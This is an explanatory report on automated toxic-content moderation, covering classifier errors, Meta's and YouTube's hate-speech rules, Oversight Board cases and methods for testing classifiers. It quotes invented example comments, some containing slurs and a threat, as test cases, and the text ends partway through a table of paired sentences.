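# Automated Toxic-Content Moderation: Why Harmful Comments Stay Up and Supportive Posts Come Down

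## How automated moderation works and the two ways it fails

Automated content moderation uses software to find posts and comments that break a platform's rules and to act on them, usually by deleting them or showing them to fewer people. Large platforms use it because no human workforce could read everything posted on them. People posted hundreds of billions of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, and Meta removed less than 1% of them (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*). Reading the worst content also harms moderators. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial moderation services, mentions outsourced moderators who earn as little as $1.80 an hour and face severe mental health problems.

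The software makes two kinds of errors. It leaves up some comments that break the rules (false negatives, or misses) and removes some that don't (false positives, or wrongful removals).

### From posting to appeal

Suppose a woman comments on Facebook, "A man on the tram called me a dirty queer this morning and nobody said a word." She is reporting abuse, and Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy lets users repeat a slur to condemn or report it if their intention is clear.

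Software checks the comment as she posts it. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes two separate steps. First, an AI model predicts whether the comment is, for instance, hate speech. Such a model is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a comment is to belong to a certain category. A separate enforcement system then acts on the prediction by deleting the comment, demoting it (showing it to fewer people) or sending it to a human reviewer. The system commonly acts when the score reaches a set threshold. Suppose the platform deletes comments that score 0.90 or higher and sends those from 0.60 up to 0.90 to a reviewer. If the word "queer" pushes the woman's comment to 0.93, the platform deletes it within moments. If the comment scores 0.75, it joins the queue for review.

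Meta orders that queue by how much harm the content could do, how fast people are sharing it, and how likely it is to break the rules. A comment with forty readers will usually wait behind a viral threat. Meta also trains its classifiers on reviewers' decisions, so when reviewers keep misjudging comments like this one, the classifiers learn the same mistake.

A comment with a low score stays up, but any other user can report it. A report does not guarantee that a person will review the comment, because Meta's software settles some reports by itself. Still, reports matter more than they used to. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announcing in January 2025 that the company would wait for a report before acting on less severe violations.

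If the platform does remove the comment, the woman can appeal, and her appeal works best when she can explain that she was quoting the man who abused her. But New America's *The Limitations of Automated Tools in Content Moderation*, an older survey of the field, found that some platforms gave users no room to add context to an appeal, and that notices often failed to explain which rule the user had broken.

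### From word lists to models that take the rules as input

In its early years, Facebook relied almost entirely on users to report content they thought inappropriate and on staff to remove it piece by piece, according to its *How We Review Content* (2020). The first automated tools were simple. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on moderation by precedent, lists keyword filters and hash matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known banned files), followed by classifiers that learn from examples. A keyword filter that blocks "queer" deletes the tram comment regardless of who wrote it or why. It also misses any insult that avoids the listed words. New America describes white supremacists who used company names such as "Google" and "Yahoo" in place of ethnic slurs.

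A trained classifier learns from comments that people have already marked as violating or permitted, so it can consider a word in context. The best known is Perspective API, a toxicity scorer from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. Researchers have used it widely, often judging other systems by its scores. It closes on 31 December 2026, which Jigsaw's *Perspective API* notice attributes to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool.

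Large language models are taking over the work. An ordinary classifier has its rule buried in its training examples, and a platform that changes the rule needs new examples. A language model can take the written rule as part of its input. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) gives the formal version. The system joins a task instruction I, the policy P and the content C into one prompt q, and the model returns

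p = P_θ(y = 1 | q),

the probability, given the prompt and the model's parameters θ, that the content violates the policy (y = 1). The output is still a score, and someone still has to pick a threshold. But the platform can now edit P in an afternoon.

A model may not follow the policy it is given. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, argue that a policy in a prompt can never completely govern a model's behaviour. The evidence so far supports them. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) tested models on posts from the social network Bluesky, and they still fell short when given the full text of its policy, about 3,000 words. Bluesky's own system also did poorly. Human annotators judged that nearly 35% of posts resembling ones it had already moderated were unsafe and had been missed.

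Platforms are adopting automated moderation while these questions remain open. By mid-2026 language models had replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and the company planned to reach nine in ten for some types of content by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. In Meta's internal tests, the models made 13% fewer errors than humans and found 10% more violations. But Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that employees complained to the Guardian that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be true, because most comments are easy to judge and an average over all of them reveals little about the hard ones.

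### Toxicity, hate speech and harassment

Classifiers and rules use three main words for the speech they aim at, and people often treat the three as synonyms.

Toxicity is the broadest category. In the definition that Hartmann and colleagues cite, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it would probably make a reader leave the discussion. It doesn't have to target anyone in particular, whereas hate speech attacks people for who they are. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* defines hate speech as any communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, because of religion, ethnicity, gender or another identity factor. It adds that international human rights law has no universal definition of the term. Meta's definition is narrower, covering direct attacks on people based on a fixed list of protected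 characteristics and excluding attacks on concepts or institutions.

Harassment concerns conduct towards a person, whatever the motive. Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* policy mentions threats, the release of personal information and unwanted malicious contact. Legal definitions often require intent and repetition, but a single comment can't establish either. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) adapted a legal definition for its labelling and had to drop both conditions for that reason. A single "Thinking of you!" looks friendly, but the same message is frightening when a stranger sends it forty times a day. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report*, bullying and harassment can be harder for software to find than other violations because they are so personal, so the company relies on people to report them.

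Toxicity, hate speech and harassment overlap. A slur shouted at the same woman every morning is all three. Researchers also define these categories differently. *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) treats toxicity as the combination of hate speech, abusive language and sexual harassment, while *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021) treats hate speech as a subset of both offensive and abusive language but distinguishes it from personal attacks, which need not concern the target's identity. Because the categories differ, a platform that uses a toxicity score to enforce a rule on hate speech will make mistakes even if the score measures toxicity perfectly.

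### Six comments

A hypothetical platform forbids threats, attacks on people for who they are, and encouragement of self-harm, but permits ordinary rudeness. It must decide whether to remove each of six invented comments.

| Comment | What it is | Right decision |
|---|---|---|
| "I know which bus you take, and tonight I'm going to hurt you." | Open threat | Remove |
| "I'm sure he is a kind man, but schools shouldn't let a gay teacher near children." | Polite remark against a group | Depends on the exact rule |
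| "A man on the tram called me a dirty queer this morning and nobody said a word." | Report of abuse | Leave up |
| "Happy birthday, you magnificent old queer. Dinner is on me." | Reclaimed slur between friends | Leave up |
| "It's a year today since I last hurt myself. If you're where I was, please talk to someone." | Account of recovery | Leave up |
| "That's the dumbest argument I've read all week. Did you even open the book?" | Rude but permitted insult | Leave up |

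The threat is easy to classify because it names an act, a victim and a time, and few harmless comments look like it. The insult is easy for a person or a hate-speech classifier, since it attacks an argument and a reader's diligence rather than a group of people. A toxicity classifier can easily misjudge it because it is rude.

In the other four, the words are a poor guide to the meaning. The remark about the teacher contains a compliment and no slurs or swearing, yet it implies that gay men endanger children. Researchers call this implicit hate, which is hate conveyed without slurs or threats, often through stereotype or irony. People, not just software, disagree about it. Meta forbids calls to exclude people from jobs because of their sexual orientation, but it allows arguments for limiting teaching jobs on that basis when they rest on religious belief. Adding a clause about scripture could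 therefore make the remark permissible.

The tram comment and the birthday comment have the opposite problem. Both contain a word that often appears in abuse, and both are harmless because of who is speaking and to whom. In the tram comment, the words "called me" indicate that the writer is reporting abuse, but nothing in the birthday comment proves that the two people are friends. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), a study of how language models treat reclaimed slurs, distinguishes between whether the written policy allows such use and whether the model follows the policy. The recovery comment shares its subject and some of its words with posts that encourage self-harm, but it supports recovery.

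Hartmann and colleagues found this pattern in commercial products after sending five million queries to moderation services from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and OpenAI. All the services let through too much implicit hate and flagged too much reclaimed language and counter-speech (speech that answers or condemns hate). They often relied on the mention of a group, such as the word "black", as a sign of hatred.

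### Counting the errors

Every decision falls into one of four cells. Suppose users post 10,000 comments, 200 of which break the rules, and the system removes 150.

| | Breaks the rules | Permitted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 120 (correct removals) | 30 (false positives) | 150 |
| Left up | 80 (false negatives) | 9,770 (correctly left up) | 9,850 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Five measures come out of this table:

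- Precision is the share of removed comments that did break the rules: 120 / 150 = 80%.
- Recall is the share of rule-breaking comments that the system catches: 120 / 200 = 60%.
- The false negative rate is the share it misses, one minus recall: 80 / 200 = 40%.
- The false positive rate is the share of permitted comments that it wrongly flags: 30 / 9,800, or about 0.3%.
- Prevalence is the share of all comments that break the rules: 200 / 10,000 = 2%.

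The same 30 wrongful removals look trivial as a false positive rate but serious as a loss of precision, because they make up one in five removals. Similarly, in the third quarter of 2025, Meta removed less than 0.1% of all content in error, but about one in ten of its removals was wrong. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) for the first half of 2026 puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

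A system can have high precision and still miss many violations. If this one had removed only the ten most blatant threats, its precision would have been 100% and its recall 5%. To measure the violations that users still see, Meta publishes prevalence, which it counts in views. Reuters' *Facebook gives estimate of bullying harassment on its platforms for first time* (2021) reported that users saw bullying and harassment 14 to 15 times in every 10,000 views on Facebook. Counting views gives more weight to a violation that a million people see than to one that nobody sees. None of these measures captures a policy gap, which is harm that the rules allow and that a better classifier would not fix. If the platform's rule permits the remark about the gay teacher, for example, the remark counts among the 9,770 comments correctly left up.

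### Who pays

A missed comment harms the person it attacks. Hartmann and colleagues link the failure to remove hate speech to exclusion, discrimination and, in some cases, violence, and note that people who feel unprotected may leave the platform. Unless the target or a bystander reports the comment, the platform may never learn of its mistake.

A speaker whose comment is wrongly removed loses the comment and sometimes the whole account. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reported in July that Meta's systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. Four months earlier, in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta had promised that people would make the final decision on such appeals. Even users who keep their accounts may start to censor themselves, as Hartmann and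 colleagues note of disabled people whose posts were wrongly removed.

Both errors often harm the same people. A gay man may have to read the remark about the teacher in the morning and have his birthday greeting to a friend deleted in the afternoon, so a platform cannot treat the errors as a conflict between one group that wants protection and another that wants to speak. Wrongful deletions also harm readers, because someone who is still hurting themselves cannot read the recovery comment once the software removes it.

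## Writing the rule: what counts as harmful enough

Whether leaving a comment up is an error depends on the rule in force. Meta's hate speech rule forbade users to compare women to household objects until 7 January 2025, when Meta deleted that line. The Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Meta's decisions, noted in *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) that the company applies new rules to everything already on its platforms. So if Meta's classifier missed such a comparison on 6 January, leaving it up was an error that day but not the next, even though the words and the women reading them were the same.

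Changing the rule also changes the platform's figures. In the worked example of 10,000 comments, the system caught 120 of 200 violations, a recall of 60%. If the platform narrows its rule so that 50 of the 80 missed comments are allowed, recall rises to 120 of 150, or 80%, and prevalence falls from 2% to 1.5%, even though the software is the same and no more comments have been deleted.

### Why a hurtful comment stays up

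A hurtful comment can stay up because the rule permits it, because the rule forbids it but the classifier gives it a low score, or because the platform flagged it or received a report but took no action. The person it hurts can't tell which happened, but each problem needs a different fix. A gap in the rules requires a new rule, a low score requires a better classifier or a lower threshold, and inaction requires more reviewers or a different way of ordering their queue.

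A platform can find out whether hurtful comments stay up because of its rule or its enforcement by asking people to apply the written rule to a sample of those comments. Suppose they read 100 and decide that the rule permits 55. In the logs, 30 of the other 45 had low scores and no reports, while 15 had high scores or reports but stayed up anyway. In this example, a perfect classifier would catch 30 more comments, but 55 would still stay up because the rule permits them.

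Platforms may fail to act even when the victim reports a post herself. In November 2025 a Facebook user posted an apparently AI-generated video in which a Scottish councillor seemed to say that refugees were welcome even if they committed rape. The councillor and someone else reported it. Meta's systems did not send the post to a human reviewer, and nobody reviewed it on appeal either, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026). The Board ruled that Meta should have removed the video as hate speech.

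Sometimes the rule itself requires Meta to leave a post up. Another Facebook video showed a woman confronting a transgender student in a university bathroom, with a caption that called the student male. Nine users reported it, but Meta's bullying rule forbids such claims about a private adult's gender only if the target reports them herself, and she hadn't. Meta told the Oversight Board that it would have found a violation if she had. The Board asked Meta to let people name trusted accounts that could report on their behalf. Meta had already objected to third-party reports because it would struggle to check the reporters' relationship to the target and might remove too much.

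### What goes into a rule

A hate speech rule needs a list of protected groups. Meta protects people on the basis of race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity and serious disease. YouTube's *Hate speech policy* covers most of these and adds age, immigration status, veteran status, and the victims of major violent events and their families. The list settles many cases before anyone has to judge the wording. A comment that calls all plumbers stupid breaks neither rule, because neither company protects people for their trade alone.

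Meta then lists forbidden attacks in two tiers of severity. Tier 1 includes slurs, comparisons to animals or germs, accusations of sexual predation or violent crime, mockery of hate crimes, and wishes that a group would die or fall ill. Tier 2 includes calls for exclusion, insults about character or intelligence, and swearing at a group. Meta protects refugees, migrants and asylum seekers as such only from Tier 1 attacks, so a user may not call immigrants rats but may call them cowards, provided the comment doesn't also target their nationality or ethnicity.

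A rule must also settle how much of a group a comment has to attack. Meta's Tier 1 exempts claims about less than half of a group, and the dispute over the councillor video depended on a similar question. Meta thought the video accused some refugees of rape, while a majority of the Board thought it accused refugees as a whole. (A minority thought it attacked the councillor's supposed opinions.) The fabricated sentence contained neither "all" nor "some", so careful readers could reach either interpretation.

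Other rules grade severity differently. Meta's bullying rule protects private individuals more than public figures, and minors more than adults. TikTok (2024), in rules it has since replaced, varied the penalty with severity. It banned explicit and implicit attacks on protected groups, and could keep posts that indirectly demeaned a group out of its main recommendation feed.

Platforms also make exceptions for some comments that would otherwise break the rule. Meta lets users repeat hateful words to condemn or report on them, use slurs about themselves or in an empowering way, and post satire that mocks the hateful element. YouTube may allow hate speech in educational, documentary, scientific or artistic material, including material that condemns, refutes or satirises it. The creator has to put that context in the video's images or sound, not just in a disclaimer in the title.

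Accounts of recovery from self-harm attack nobody, so they fall outside hate speech rules. Meta's hateful conduct rule mentions self-injury only to forbid wishing it on a protected group. Whether these accounts stay up depends on the wording of the platform's separate rule on self-harm. A ban on encouraging self-harm permits the recovery comment from the previous section, but a ban on describing self-harm would forbid it unless the platform wrote in an exception.

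### The six comments under two rules

The table applies Meta's and YouTube's published rules to the six invented comments. The verdicts are interpretations of those rules, and the companies' reviewers might decide otherwise.

| Comment | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Threat about the bus | Remove | Remove |
| Polite remark about the gay teacher | Remove, unless the argument is religious | Remove only if it promotes hatred |
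| Report of the slur on the tram | Leave up | Leave up |
| Birthday greeting with "queer" | Leave up if the friendly intention is clear | Leave up |
| Account of recovery | Leave up | Leave up |
| "Dumbest argument I've read all week" | Leave up | Leave up |

Meta's exemption for religious arguments could keep the remark about the teacher up, but YouTube's rule has no such exemption. A Meta reviewer who relies on the policy's introduction might permit the remark even without a religious argument, because Meta writes there that it wants to allow calls for exclusion in discussions of homosexuality. YouTube's rule has no clause about jobs either, so the remark breaks it only if a reviewer decides it spreads a stereotype that promotes hatred.

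The birthday greeting is safer on YouTube than on Meta. Meta forbids describing people with slurs, even affectionately. If Meta counts "queer" as a slur, the greeting needs an exception as empowering speech with a clear intention. The writer is describing a friend, not himself, and the reviewer has to judge his intention without knowing either man. YouTube forbids slurs only when they incite or promote hatred, and its *Harassment & cyberbullying policies* forbid prolonged insults or slurs. One warm sentence breaks neither rule, so it needs no exception.

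YouTube and Meta disagree about the comment "gay people are mentally ill". YouTube forbids claims that a protected group is mentally deficient or diseased, while Meta explicitly permits such claims when they concern gender or sexual orientation.

### What Meta changed in January 2025

Meta added that permission on 7 January 2025, when it renamed its hate speech rule "Hateful conduct" and rewrote much of it. Meta published a marked-up version of the old text. Besides the line about household objects, it dropped its bans on:

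- calling transgender or non-binary people "it"
- denying that a protected group exists
- writing "I hate" or "I don't like" about a protected group, or admitting to being racist or homophobic
- declaring one sex superior to the other (claims about inherent intelligence remain forbidden unless the writer supports them)
- blaming a protected group for spreading the coronavirus.

It also now lets users argue for keeping women out of military, police and teaching jobs, and for keeping gay people out of them if the argument is religious. Users may call for excluding people by sex or gender from bathrooms, sports and some schools.

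Some summaries overstated the change. Axios' *Meta's new policies open gate to hate* (2025) reported that users could now call ethnic groups "filth". Meta did remove filth from Tier 1, but Tier 2 still forbids calling a protected group dirty. Immigrants lost more because Tier 2 does not protect them, so users may now call them filth or thieves. *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025) listed comparisons of Black people to farm equipment among the newly permitted speech, but Meta still forbids them as a historical stereotype. Before the change, Meta's unpublished guidance already let users call for gender-based exclusion from sports, and let specialist teams, but not ordinary reviewers, approve similar calls about bathrooms.

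Meta's stated reason was free expression. Mark Zuckerberg said the company would drop restrictions on subjects such as immigration and gender that were "out of touch with mainstream discourse". Meta also argued that its users should be able to say what people can say on television or in Congress. It told the Oversight Board that publishing the bathroom exception made the rule more transparent and simpler to enforce. In *Embracing Expression at Meta Requires Changes that Transcend Politics*, Inserra (2025), a fellow at the libertarian Cato Institute, praised the changes for encouraging freer expression and reducing moderation mistakes.

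The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that had long complained that Meta removed too much, at first welcomed the company's announcement. Two days later, after reading the new hateful conduct rule, EFF condemned it as selective. It asked why, if Meta's standard was what people say in Congress, the company had mainly loosened its rules on speech against LGBTQ people. Meta's text supports this objection, since an allegation of mental illness still breaks the rule if it targets a race or a religion. EFF wanted Meta to stop over-removing other posts instead, such as those about abortion and sex work.

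Critics also predicted violence offline, which is harder to establish. Meta denies a related claim, that the changes fuelled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. The Oversight Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and without publishing any prior study of their effect on human rights. It also asked Meta to remove the word "transgenderism", which it did not consider neutral. The Board's policy recommendations aren't binding, and the word is still in the rule. Meta declined to commit to any substantive change, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

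### The argument from intent

Meta's exceptions depend on what the writer meant. In *The unappreciated role of intent in algorithmic moderation of abusive content*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2025) argue that this dependence explains why automated moderation both leaves up harmful comments and removes supportive ones. They reason that most platform policies and legal definitions make abuse depend on the speaker's state of mind, which software can't reliably infer from the words alone. Software therefore needs other information, such as the surrounding conversation or the history between the two people.

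Researchers seldom take context into account. Of 42 reviewed papers describing datasets of abusive content, 20 mentioned intent in connection with labelling and 15 gave the labellers any context. Only three did both and also asked whom the comment targeted. Of 168 papers on detection models, 16 used information about the user. A model trained on labels assigned without context cannot learn to tell a friend's greeting from a stranger's insult.

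In one of their examples, the toxicity classifier ToxicBERT marks "I'm going to kill you if you leave the dishes for me again" as a threat. This example is weaker than it looks, because anyone can tell from the sentence alone that it's a figure of speech, and a better model could too. The birthday greeting is a harder case, because even a better model couldn't tell from the text whether the two men are friends.

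One reply is to judge comments by the harm they do, regardless of intent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some moderation frameworks work this way, especially for misinformation. This suits the target, who is hurt whether or not the writer meant it. YouTube partly does this by forbidding users to shout at someone that a protected group are "pests", even if that person doesn't belong to the group. But harm also depends on context. The birthday greeting is harmless because the reader is a friend, so a moderator judging harm still has to know who the reader is.

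Another reply comes from law, where courts have always had to judge intentions from outside. Wang and colleagues note that courts treat a signature as evidence that someone meant to make a contract. TikTok took the same approach in its 2024 rule against publishing someone's personal information with malicious intent, looking for signs of malice in captions and hashtags, but a short comment may have neither. Wang and colleagues suggest asking users about their purpose before they post, which could produce evidence and also make people pause. Abusers could lie, but the question would at least give someone commenting as a friend a chance to explain.

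More context also has drawbacks. Wang and colleagues warn that labellers who see more context may disagree more because they interpret it differently, and that collecting users' past exchanges raises privacy concerns.

Some comments will stay ambiguous whatever evidence a platform collects, so its rule needs a default for them. Meta has opposite defaults for slurs and indirect attacks. If someone uses a slur and the intention is unclear, Meta may remove the comment. But Meta told the Oversight Board that it tends to leave up indirect or ambiguous attacks, because removing them would interfere with people's ability to discuss ideas. As a result, the birthday greeting may be removed, while a hint that gay men endanger children is likely to stay up. These defaults can cause both of the errors this report examines before a classifier has scored anything.

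### A phrase with several meanings

In *Posts That Include "From the River to the Sea"* (2024), members of the Oversight Board disagreed about how to treat posts whose meaning was in doubt. The phrase refers to the land between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, which covers Israel and the occupied Palestinian territories. It has a long history in the Palestinian protest movement, and many people use it to call for equal rights and self-determination. Hamas, which Meta designates as a dangerous organisation, included it in its 2017 charter, and many Jewish people hear it as a call to destroy Israel by force. On the public Facebook pages that researchers could search, the phrase appeared in English about 1,400 times in the six months before the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023 and more than 82,000 times in the six months after.

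The Board reviewed a comment with the phrase as a hashtag, an image of watermelon slices spelling it out, and a community group's statement of solidarity with Palestinians. The image had about 8 million views, and 937 users reported it. All the Board's members agreed that the three posts should stay up, because none called for violence or praised Hamas, and the surrounding words and symbols expressed solidarity.

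They split over what Meta should do when such signs are missing. The majority held that a phrase with several meanings can't break a rule by itself. If a post combines the phrase with a call for violence, Meta may remove it, but only because of the call. The majority rejected a ban, a presumption of removal, and even the use of the phrase as a signal to send a post for review. The last point applies to software, because a classifier that raises a post's score for containing the phrase is using it as such a signal.

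A minority thought that 7 October had changed the phrase's meaning. They wanted Meta to presume that a post containing the phrase glorifies Hamas unless there are clear signs to the contrary, and to teach moderators what those signs are. The majority thought this would silence legitimate political speech during a war. The minority thought the majority's approach would leave coded support for terrorism online at a time of rising danger to Jewish people.

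The choice depends partly on how often people who post the bare phrase mean solidarity, which nobody had measured. If nearly all of them do, the minority's presumption would remove many innocent posts to catch a few endorsements of Hamas. Outside experts found no post using the phrase that explicitly supported the attacks, but their search tool didn't show what Meta had already removed. Meta's staff reviewed posts with the phrase as a hashtag and found only a handful of violations, all for reasons other than the phrase. This evidence favours the majority, though the Board said it needed more data, and Meta had not studied how people use the phrase across its platforms.

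### A test from human-rights law

The Board judged the posts by the three conditions a state must meet to restrict expression under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. It applies them to Meta because the company has committed itself to the United Nations' principles on business and human rights.

The rule must be clear enough for people to know what it forbids and for moderators to know what to remove. Meta's 2025 text is unclear in places. In the introduction, Meta promises to remove expressions of contempt, but the detailed list no longer contains "I despise", so a user can't easily tell whether "I despise Muslims" is allowed.

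The restriction must also have a legitimate aim, such as protecting other people's rights to life or equality. The Board has repeatedly held that protecting people from offence is not enough. Removing "That's the dumbest argument I've read all week" just because it was hurtful would therefore fail this test.

Finally, the restriction must be necessary and proportionate. It has to work, intrude as little as possible, and not burden speech more than the interest it protects can justify. The Board assesses the risk of incitement with six factors from the Rabat Plan of Action, a set of UN-backed guidelines on incitement to hatred: the context, the speaker's position, the intent, the content and form of the words, how far they spread, and how likely harm is. In the "From the River to the Sea" case, the watermelon image's 8 million views didn't count towards removal, because the risk of harm was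 unclear in the first place.

Most of these factors lie outside the comment itself, which makes the test difficult to automate. People applying the test also disagree. In the bathroom case, and in a second about a video of a transgender girl winning a race, the majority of the Oversight Board found the link between removing the videos and preventing harm too weak. A minority, using the same law, found an imminent risk of discrimination, hostility or violence. The test does rule out deleting the remark about the gay teacher if showing it to fewer people would protect gay teachers just as well.

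## Testing a classifier on hard cases

Once a platform has settled its rule, it can test whether a classifier applies it. Overall accuracy is a poor guide. In the worked example, only 200 of the 10,000 comments break the rules, so software that removed nothing would be 98% accurate and miss every violation. A useful test includes comments that are hard to judge, and measures how many permitted comments the classifier flags and how many violations it misses.

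### Reporting both error rates

Hartmann and colleagues tested their five commercial services this way between March and August 2024. They used four public datasets that already had labels for hateful and harmless texts. HateXplain consists of short posts and Civil Comments of longer ones, and the hate in both is mostly open. In the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen it is mostly implicit. People wrote the SBIC posts, while a language model generated much of ToxiGen. These are some of the results:

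| Service | Dataset | Harmless texts flagged | Hateful texts missed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | ToxiGen | 1.2% | 75.4% | 61.6% |
| Perspective | HateXplain | 42.3% | 20.6% | 70.6% |
| Perspective | Civil Comments | 3.3% | 20.9% | 87.8% |
| OpenAI | HateXplain | 41.1% | 8.9% | 78.0% |
| OpenAI | SBIC | 9.0% | 53.4% | 67.4% |
| Google | Civil Comments | 58.4% | 1.8% | 69.9% |
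| Amazon | Civil Comments | 7.5% | 8.1% | 92.2% |

Google's moderation service on Civil Comments and OpenAI's on SBIC have nearly the same accuracy but make opposite errors. Google's flagged more than half of the harmless comments and missed almost no hate. OpenAI's flagged few harmless posts but missed more than half of the hateful ones. A platform that compared only accuracy could not tell which error was more common.

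The table also shows that a service's strictness varies by dataset. Perspective flagged about one in eighty harmless texts in ToxiGen and more than two in five in HateXplain. Across the five services, wrongful flags were most common in tests of open abuse and misses were most common in tests of implicit hate, so a test with only one kind of hate will hide one kind of error.

### A good ranking with a badly placed threshold

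The audit also reports AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen hateful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 100% means every hateful text scores higher than every harmless one, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Suppose a classifier gives four hateful comments the scores 0.62, 0.44, 0.41 and 0.38, and four harmless comments 0.30, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.12. Every hateful comment scores higher than every harmless one, so the AUC is 100%. But if the platform removes comments that score 0.50 or higher, it catches only one of the four hateful comments and gets five of its eight decisions right, an accuracy of 62.5%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 makes all eight decisions right without changing the classifier.

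Perspective's result on ToxiGen is similar, with an AUC of 82.9% and an accuracy of 61.6%. Most of the hateful texts scored higher than most of the harmless ones but still fell below the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught many more of them, but it would also have flagged more harmless texts because the ranking was imperfect. AUC exceeded accuracy in most of the audit's results, which Hartmann and colleagues read as a sign that badly placed thresholds caused some of the errors.

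Changing the threshold can't fix a low AUC. Google's service, for example, had an AUC of 52.2% on HateXplain, so it could barely tell hateful posts from harmless ones.

AUC also depends on which texts are tested. Jigsaw's documentation gives Perspective an AUC of 97% to 99%. The audit found 97% on Civil Comments, which Jigsaw published, but only 70% to 83% on the other three datasets. Jigsaw's figure may be correct for comments like those in its own dataset, but a platform with different users can't rely on it.

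### Changing only the group

Comparing error rates between groups can also show whether a classifier treats speech about Muslims, for example, worse than speech about women, but the comparison is fair only if the test texts about each group are equally hard. *Same Sentence, Different Construct (2026)* reports that GLM, a Chinese language model, wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. But eight of its 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test included for only some groups. When the researchers held the wording constant, the excess shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Gaps between groups in missed hate mostly remained after the same check.

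The audit's second test holds the wording constant from the start. Hartmann and colleagues took a sentence, replaced only the word for a minority group with the word for the corresponding majority group, and subtracted the minority version's score from the majority version's. Averaged over the five services, "Being Jewish is fun" scored 0.40 and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36, so the difference is

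0.36 − 0.40 = −0.04.

A negative number means that the classifier treats the minority version as more hateful. Only the name of the group changed, so it must account for the gap. The removal threshold determines whether the gap changes a decision. A platform that removes comments scoring 0.38 or higher would delete the sentence about being Jewish and keep the one about being Christian, while a platform with a threshold of 0.50 would keep both.

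The auditors repeated this with 34 pairs of words, on about 25,700 sentence pairs built from templates and 9,200 adapted from HateXplain. LGBTQIA+ terms fared worst. For "gay" the average difference was −0.24, so switching "straight" to "gay" could push many comments over the threshold. The bias was sometimes reversed, with "Being Asian is fun" scoring 0.21 and "Being White is fun" 0.33. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

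The swap test needs no labels, because a tester can tell that two versions of a sentence should get the same score without deciding whether either is hateful. But the two versions must mean the same thing apart from the group they name. If a tester changes "gay" to "straight" in "schools shouldn't let a gay teacher near children", the scores ought to differ, because the original draws on a stereotype about gay men that has no straight equivalent. Short, neutral sentences avoid this problem, but they leave out most of what people say in real arguments.

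The two kinds of test can give different results. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, although half were harmless. Its errors on texts about Muslims led the auditors to expect a strong bias in the swap test too, but they found no such bias against words for Muslims and could not fully explain why. A platform should run both tests, since either one alone could have been misleading about Google's service.

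Testers can also change who seems to be speaking. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that language models sometimes reversed their verdict on a text when the speaker's apparent ethnicity changed. Larger models did so less often.

### Pairs of nearly identical sentences

Another way to test a classifier is to write a hateful sentence, change a few words to make it harmless, and see whether the classifier's label changes too. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built the best-known set of this kind, *HateCheck*. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 staff members of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 separate tests. Eighteen cover different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and insults with deliberate misspellings. The other 11 cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", the counterpart of "I hate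 immigrants". Each test contains between 30 and 189 sentences, with 3,728 in total.

Five trained people labelled every sentence, and the researchers kept only those where at least four agreed with the intended label. Scoring each type of sentence separately reveals weaknesses that an average would hide. When the researchers tested Perspective in December 2020, it recognised 89.5% of the hateful sentences, including every direct threat, but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It correctly classified 98% of harmless swearing, 28.4% of reclaimed slurs, 15.6% of sentences that quoted hate in order to condemn it, and 3.8% of negated hate such as "No Muslim deserves to die".

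SiftNinja, another commercial product, had the highest score on the harmless sentences, classifying 86.6% of them correctly, because it let nearly everything through. It recognised only 9% of the hateful sentences.

A platform can write its own pairs. The table gives each of the six example comments a near-twin that calls for the opposite decision.

| Remove | Leave up |
|---|---|
| "I know which bus you take, and tonight I'm going to hurt you." | "I know which bus you take, and tonight I'm going to beat you home." |
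| "I'm sure he is a kind man, but schools shouldn't let a gay teacher near children." | "I'm sure he is a kind man, but schools shouldn't let an untrained teacher near children." |
| "A dirty queer sat by me on the tram this morning and nobody said a word." | "A man on the tram called me a dirty queer this morning and nobody said a word." |
| "Happy birthday, you disgusting old queer. I hope it's your last." | "Happy birthday, you magnificent old queer. Dinner is on me." |
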